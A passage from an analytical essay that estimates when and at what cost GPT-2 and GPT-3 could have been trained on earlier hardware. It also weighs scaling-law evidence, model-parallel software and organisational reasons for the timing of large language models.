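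Neural networks ran on large computers well before their successes of about 2012, which also casts doubt on the idea that laboratories lend machines only after good results. Zhang, McKenna and colleagues (1989), in *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*, trained networks on a machine with about 64,000 processors. It handled 180 million connections a second, thousands of times the speed of the workstation used that year to train a network to read zip codes. Long and Gupta also got time on a BlueGene/L. These look like short tests, though, and lending a machine for half an hour is a much smaller favour than lending it for five months.

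The spread of GPT-2 fits dynomight's account. OpenAI first withheld the full model, but in August 2019, six months after the announcement, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own version, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. dynomight concludes that secrecy about technical details does little good, because the demonstration itself prompts rivals to start work. But besides knowing that GPT-2 worked, the Brown graduates had OpenAI's paper and the same generation of hardware.

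### What Livermore would have had to give up

In 2005, scientists at Livermore were already using BlueGene/L during its acceptance tests, mostly to study how materials behave. One simulation followed about half a billion atoms and won that year's Gordon Bell award, the leading prize in supercomputing. The machine could be divided into sections to run several programs at once, but each section ran only one at a time. Training GPT-2 on the whole machine would therefore have stopped all of this work for two to five months, or 4% to 11% of BlueGene/L's four years as the fastest computer in the world. Training on half the machine would have taken twice as long and used the same share of its computing time over those four years.

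Governments can spend such sums on science, as Gwern later pointed out about GPT-3, but it is less clear that the laboratory would have got enough in return. GPT-2 wrote fluent paragraphs that often wandered off the subject, and even in 2019 it had few practical uses. A director who knew exactly how good it would be could sensibly have preferred to run the half-billion-atom simulation. It would have been more valuable to learn that models ten or a hundred times larger would keep improving, but no machine of 2005 could have trained those in a reasonable time.

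## GPT-3: who could have paid for it, and when?

OpenAI's GPT-3 is nearly the same network as GPT-2, made 117 times larger. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that it could do many tasks nobody had trained it for if its input included some worked examples. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it answered 64.3% of the questions correctly with no examples and 71.2% with dozens of them. With the examples, it beat programs trained for that test.

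The network has 174.6 billion parameters, and its training text came to 300 billion tokens:

6 × 174.6 × 10⁹ × 300 × 10⁹ = 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation as the middle estimate for GPT-2. BlueGene/L, the top supercomputer of 2005, would have needed 50 years to do it. Outsiders estimated that the run cost around $5 million, and Andy Jones guessed that wages added another $10 million. The transformer had been public since 2017 and Google had enough text by 2007, so GPT-3's date depended mostly on who would pay for the computing.

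### Fifty thousand gaming cards

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked how large a training run somebody could have done with the GTX 580, the card that trained AlexNet. Its simulator models how a great many cards share one run and how much time they lose passing data to each other. It found that 16 million cards could have done 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. At about $300 a card, they would have cost $5 billion. GPT-3 needs far less:

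3.14 × 10²³ ÷ 10²⁶ = 0.00314

0.00314 × 16 million = 50,000 cards

50,000 × $300 = $15 million

This assumes the cards run at about half their peak speed. Epoch AI labels several of its inputs as guesses, including network delays. AlexNet's code reached about 30% of peak on two cards. At that rate, GPT-3 would have needed 84,000 cards, costing $25 million, or $42 million at the launch price of $500 each.

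Epoch AI assumed eight cards to a computer, so 50,000 cards would also have needed 6,250 computers. If each computer cost $5,000 with its share of a fast network, which is only a guess, they would have added $31 million, twice the price of the cards. The cards draw 244 watts each, or 12 megawatts in total, so three months of electricity for them would have added only about $1.6 million at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

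Breakdowns would have been a nuisance. If a card fails on average once in five years, a cluster of 50,000 loses 27 a day. One copy of GPT-3 with Adam's running averages takes up 2.8 terabytes, so it would have had to be spread across more than 900 of these cards. The operators would have had to save the state of the run many times a day and restart it after each failure. They would also have needed trial runs. OpenAI trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, which together used 14% as much compute as the full-size model.

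The hardware would therefore realistically have cost $50 million to $80 million, excluding wages and trial runs. That is 1% to 1.5% of what Google spent on research and development in 2011.

### Titan and the V100

Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the fastest in the world in late 2012. According to MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, it cost $97 million including an upgrade, ran for seven years and had a peak speed of 27 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At a utilisation of 25%, GPT-3 would have taken

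3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (27 × 10¹⁵ × 0.25) = 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds, or 18 months

Using Titan for eighteen months would have cost about $20 million as a share of its purchase price, plus $6 million for electricity. That estimate assumes Titan would run at 25% of its peak speed, and the only support MIT FutureTech gives for this figure is answers from two language models calling it reasonable. The peak speed is also for 64-bit numbers, while GPT-3 needs no more than 32 bits. Titan's graphics cards handled 32-bit numbers about three times as fast, which would have cut the run to six or seven months and the cost to about $10 million.

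OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, a data-centre card released in 2017. Jones assumed a price of $10,000 and a working speed of 30 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about a quarter of the card's peak. At that speed, one card would take 332 years, and finishing in three months would take about 1,330 cards, which would cost $13 million. Renting V100s from Amazon in late 2017, at about $3 an hour each, would have cost $9 million. The usual estimate for 2020 implies about half that hourly price.

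| Hardware | Available | Time to train GPT-3 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 to 84,000 GTX 580 cards | 2010 | 3 months | $50 million to $80 million, with computers and network |
| Titan | late 2012 | 6 to 18 months | $10 million to $27 million, as a share of its lifetime cost |
| 1,330 V100 cards | late 2017 | 3 months | $9 million to rent, $13 million to buy |

In 2017, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, used nearly as much compute as GPT-3 would need to train AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. It also cites cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3, but different people made these estimates using different prices, so the ratio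 between them means little. The compute figures are more reliable, and they show that a large company would commit nearly this much compute to a project it believed in.

With the 2020 recipe, someone with $50 million to $80 million could therefore have built GPT-3 as early as about 2011, nine years before OpenAI announced it. A budget of around $10 million would have been enough by early 2018, a little over two years before the announcement. On OpenAI's own budget, GPT-3 could hardly have come any earlier than it did.

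### No budget would have been enough in 1946

MIT FutureTech's main calculation goes back much further, to ENIAC, the electronic computer that the US Army acquired in 1946. ENIAC did about 500 operations a second, cost $487,000 and ran for nine years. In that time it could have done 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, at a total cost of about $12 million in today's money. At that price, the 10²⁶ FLOP that MIT FutureTech assumes for a current model such as Claude Opus would cost $9 × 10²¹, or 70 million times the world's yearly economic output. GPT-3 would have cost more than 200,000 times that output.

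MIT FutureTech concludes that inefficient hardware, rather than low spending, held AI back for most of the last 70 years, but two parts of its calculation need correcting. The cost of the same run falls from $9 × 10²¹ on ENIAC to $12 billion on Titan, a factor of 719 billion, not the published 719 trillion. MIT FutureTech then compares this fall with growth in "investment" of 1.5 times a year. That is almost exactly the rate at which Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute grew before 2010, and compute grows when hardware gets cheaper as well as when people spend more.

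The conclusion still holds after both corrections, at least up to 2012. The compute used in a typical training run grew 1.5-fold a year, or by a factor of about 400 billion between 1946 and 2012, while the cost of an operation fell by an even larger factor. Better hardware therefore accounts for practically all of the growth, and spending on a typical run hardly rose.

But this argument does not cover the years just before GPT-3. By MIT FutureTech's own figures, a government or a very large company could have paid for 10²⁶ FLOP in 2012, which is 300 times what GPT-3 needs. From then on, the price of hardware doesn't explain why Google did not build GPT-3, though it does explain why a university did not.

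### What the money would have bought

A director who had $10 million to spend in 2018 had little idea what a giant language model would be able to do. The first systematic evidence came from Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese company Baidu. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, they measured how errors shrank in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition as they trained models on more data. In all four, the errors followed a power law, which means that every tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by the same factor. Someone who finds such a law in small experiments can use it to forecast the result of a large one.

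Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found power laws for language models at OpenAI, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The loss depended on the size of the model, the amount of text and the compute, while the network's exact width and depth hardly mattered. They also found that larger models learn more from each piece of text. On a fixed budget, it was therefore best to train a very large model on a modest amount of text and stop early. OpenAI's formula for the best loss at a given amount of compute is

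loss = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048)

where *C* is in petaflop/s-days, a unit of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If GPT-2 took 10²¹ FLOP, or about 12 of these units, the formula gives a loss of 2.3. For GPT-3's 3,640 units it gives 1.7, so 300 times the compute cuts the loss by about a quarter. Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay from 2020, says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, but he compares a figure for GPT-2 in bits with one for GPT-3 in natural logarithms.

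The formula would have reassured an investor that the run would not fail, but it didn't show what a model with a loss of 1.7 would be good for. Gwern, who thinks highly of the scaling laws, knew of nobody who had predicted GPT-3's abilities in numbers. The best hint came from GPT-2 in February 2019, but its results were a weak reason to spend millions of dollars. GPT-2 could do a few tasks without special training, though badly. It answered 4% of the questions in a test called Natural Questions, where GPT-3 later reached 29.9%.

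Some evidence in early 2020 suggested that making models larger was bringing diminishing returns. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG scored only 1.5 percentage points higher than a model half its size. One group of researchers concluded that enlarging hardware and data by further orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Gwern also thought at the time that the gains from scale had perhaps begun to shrink. GPT-3 then raised the best LAMBADA score from 68.0% to 76.2%, and to 86.4% when its input included examples.

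### Splitting a model across machines

Training GPT-2 takes about 25 GB of memory, most of the 32 GB on the largest V100 card. Training GPT-3 takes 2.8 terabytes, so one copy of the model needs at least 88 of these cards. Anyone who wanted to go far beyond GPT-2 therefore had to split a single model across many cards.

One way is to give each card a few of the layers. The first card passes its output to the second, and so on, but then only one card works at a time. Google's GPipe, from November 2018, cuts each batch of examples into pieces, so that the first card can start on the next piece while the second works on the last one. With *p* cards and *m* pieces, the share of time that each card stands idle is

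idle share = (*p* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *p* − 1)

With eight cards and a single piece, each is idle for 88% of the time. With 32 pieces, this falls to 18%.

Nvidia's Megatron-LM, from September 2019, divides each layer among several cards. Each column in the result of a matrix multiplication depends on only one column of the layer's parameters, so each card can store some of the columns and compute its part of the result. The cards must exchange results in every layer, which requires very fast links. Microsoft's ZeRO followed in October 2019. When several groups of cards train on different text, each group normally keeps a full copy of the parameters, the gradients and Adam's averages. ZeRO stores each of these numbers only once and sends it to the cards that need it.

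Brown and colleagues divided GPT-3 among processors, both by layers and within layers. They credit two OpenAI researchers, Rewon Child and Mark Chen, with an early version of the method, so OpenAI did not simply wait for other companies' software. The basic idea was older. AlexNet was split across two graphics cards, and in 2012 Google engineers described DistBelief, a system that had spread networks of more than a billion parameters over many ordinary computers. A rich company could probably have written the software for GPT-3 several years earlier, though it might have taken a good team a year.

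| Ingredient | Date |
|---|---|
| Enough text at Google | 2007 |
| Hardware for $50 million to $80 million | 2010 |
| Transformer | June 2017 |
| Hardware for about $10 million | late 2017 |
| Power laws from Baidu | December 2017 |
| GPipe | November 2018 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 |
| Megatron-LM and ZeRO | September and October 2019 |
| OpenAI's scaling laws | January 2020 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 |

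The scaling laws came last. They were published only four months before GPT-3, though OpenAI knew of them earlier. Brown and colleagues credit Kaplan and McCandlish with first predicting that a giant language model would keep improving, and with using the laws to decide how large to make it. Once OpenAI had the evidence and the software, it built GPT-3 quickly.

Before 2017, a builder would also have lacked the transformer. Gwern thinks recurrent networks would probably have worked, given more compute. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, however, an LSTM trained with all of GPT-3's compute would only match a modern transformer trained with about a nine-hundredth of it, or 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is less than most estimates of the compute used to train GPT-2. This comparison extrapolates the curves even further than the same one for GPT-2 did. Still, a company that spent $80 million on graphics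 cards in 2011 would have seriously risked getting something no better than GPT-2.

### Nerve or evidence?

Gwern attributes the delay to disbelief in scaling. He thinks Google and DeepMind had the machines, the money and the people, but lacked "the courage of their convictions". He thought Google Brain, the company's other AI laboratory, was too practical for something so expensive and speculative, and that DeepMind expected to build intelligence piece by piece, inventing the right method for each part. OpenAI could not compete that way on its smaller budget, so it had little to lose by betting on larger models.

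He later said GPT-3 had used up one kind of overhang, the hardware that an ordinary industrial research budget could buy. Another jump of the same size would cost far more, though still little compared with what drug companies or particle physicists spend.

Google's spending on T5, an 11-billion-parameter language model it announced in October 2019, complicates this account. T5 took 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, a tenth of GPT-3's compute, but Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate that the whole project may have cost $10 million, about twice the price of GPT-3's final run. Google was evidently willing to spend that much on language models, but it spread the money over many experiments comparing methods instead of putting most of it into one large model.

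Google also had less reason to make that decision. Until January 2020, the public evidence consisted mainly of Baidu's power laws, which came from much smaller models, and GPT-2's promising but poor scores. Results from larger models were mixed enough to mislead even Gwern. On this view, Google's researchers behaved sensibly given what they knew, and OpenAI had better evidence because it had run the experiments. But Google could have run them too, and this doesn't explain why it didn't.

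People who were involved stress belief and organisation. Ilya Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the ideas had all existed and that, after data and compute, the missing piece was "conviction". But he was describing a lack of labelled data and doubts that large networks could be trained at all, which fits the years before AlexNet better than 2019. He also has an interest in this account because he was one of the people who had that conviction.

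David Luan worked at both OpenAI and Google. Brown and colleagues thank him for early support in scaling up GPT-3, and he later led work on large language models at Google. In a 2024 interview, he said that researchers at Google Brain bought computing time with internal credits, and that anyone who wanted a giant run had to persuade around twenty colleagues to give up their own work. If he is right, even if nobody at Google rejected the idea of a larger model, the system for sharing machines made one very hard to arrange, however much money the company had. Sam Altman's account fits this: OpenAI's chief executive has said that having less compute than its rivals kept the company small and focused.

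The two explanations predict different reactions to GPT-3. If rivals had held back for lack of evidence, its success should have changed their plans, whereas rivals who rejected the whole approach would have found reasons to dismiss it. Gwern seemed right at first. In October 2020, five months after the announcement, he could find no other model of this kind with more than 17 billion parameters. But DeepMind had apparently started on Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, within months of GPT-3, and did not announce it until December 2021. In August 2021 AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, released a model with slightly more parameters than GPT-3 and about the same compute. A small company had found the money, the engineers and the will to do this within fifteen months, so a lack of evidence explains more of the delay than Gwern allows.

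### The hundredfold projects that did not come

Jones's July 2020 forecast that GPT-3 would set off projects 100 times larger within months tests the overhang interpretation. By his rough count, Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment. A training run 100 times the size of GPT-3's would take 3.14 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's A100, new in 2020, had a peak speed of 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s. At a third of that speed, 39,000 A100s could have done the run in three months. At $20,000 each, they would have cost about $770 million, which all three companies could have afforded.

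For the models in between, compute is calculated as six operations per parameter per token. OpenAI has never published a figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is consistent with the hardware Epoch AI describes, about 20,000 A100 cards worth $400 million. Running at a third of their peak speed, they would have needed a little under four months to do that much computation.

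| Model | Announced | Months after the forecast | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | October 2021 | 15 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 3 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 21 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 32 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 64 |

Google's Gemini Ultra was probably the first known model to pass 100 times GPT-3, in December 2023, more than three years after the forecast. Nine months after his essay, Jones had already called it "shrill" and written that persuading the people with the budgets was much harder than he had thought, though he still believed they could afford far larger models.

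If an overhang had existed and only a demonstration was missing, compute should have jumped above its trend after GPT-3. Jones cited a trend of doubling every three and a half months, but compute doubled only about every six months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. That is close to the 5.7 months that Sevilla and colleagues found for ordinary models between 2010 and 2022, and faster than the ten months they found for the very largest ones. Compute for the largest models therefore grew faster after GPT-3, but only at the pace that the rest of the field had kept for a decade.

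Part of the explanation is that, although the money for a hundredfold run existed in 2020, the cards still had to be made and connected. Sevilla and colleagues point to the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, when graphics cards in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times their list price and Nvidia reportedly struggled to supply enough A100s. Retail prices for single gaming cards are a poor guide to what a large company could order, but 39,000 of the newest card would have been hard for anyone to get.

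Budgets mattered too, especially at OpenAI, the one laboratory that plainly believed in scaling up models. Microsoft had given it $500 million in cloud computing credits. At GPT-3's price, a training run 100 times larger would have cost $460 million, leaving only $40 million for experiments.

A much larger run would also have posed engineering problems that buying more cards could not solve. Brown and colleagues found a bug in the program that removed test questions from GPT-3's training text, and they could not afford to train the model again. A similar mistake in a run 100 times larger could have wasted hundreds of millions of dollars. According to *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI made predictable scaling a large focus of the project because it could not tune such a large model by trial and error. Its engineers fitted a curve of the same form as Gundlach and colleagues' to models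 that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run began, they used the curve to predict its final loss accurately. A company that rushed into a hundredfold run in 2020 would not have had this way of predicting the result.

Caution about safety delayed GPT-4's release more visibly than its training. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, two years after Jones's forecast, and spent part of the next seven months testing it for dangerous behaviour. DeepMind kept quiet about Gopher for a year, for whatever reason, which shows that publication can lag well behind the work. Such secrecy could hide a training run several times larger than any public one, but probably not one 100 times larger than GPT-3 in 2020 or 2021, because that would have required tens of thousands of new cards when everyone was short of them.
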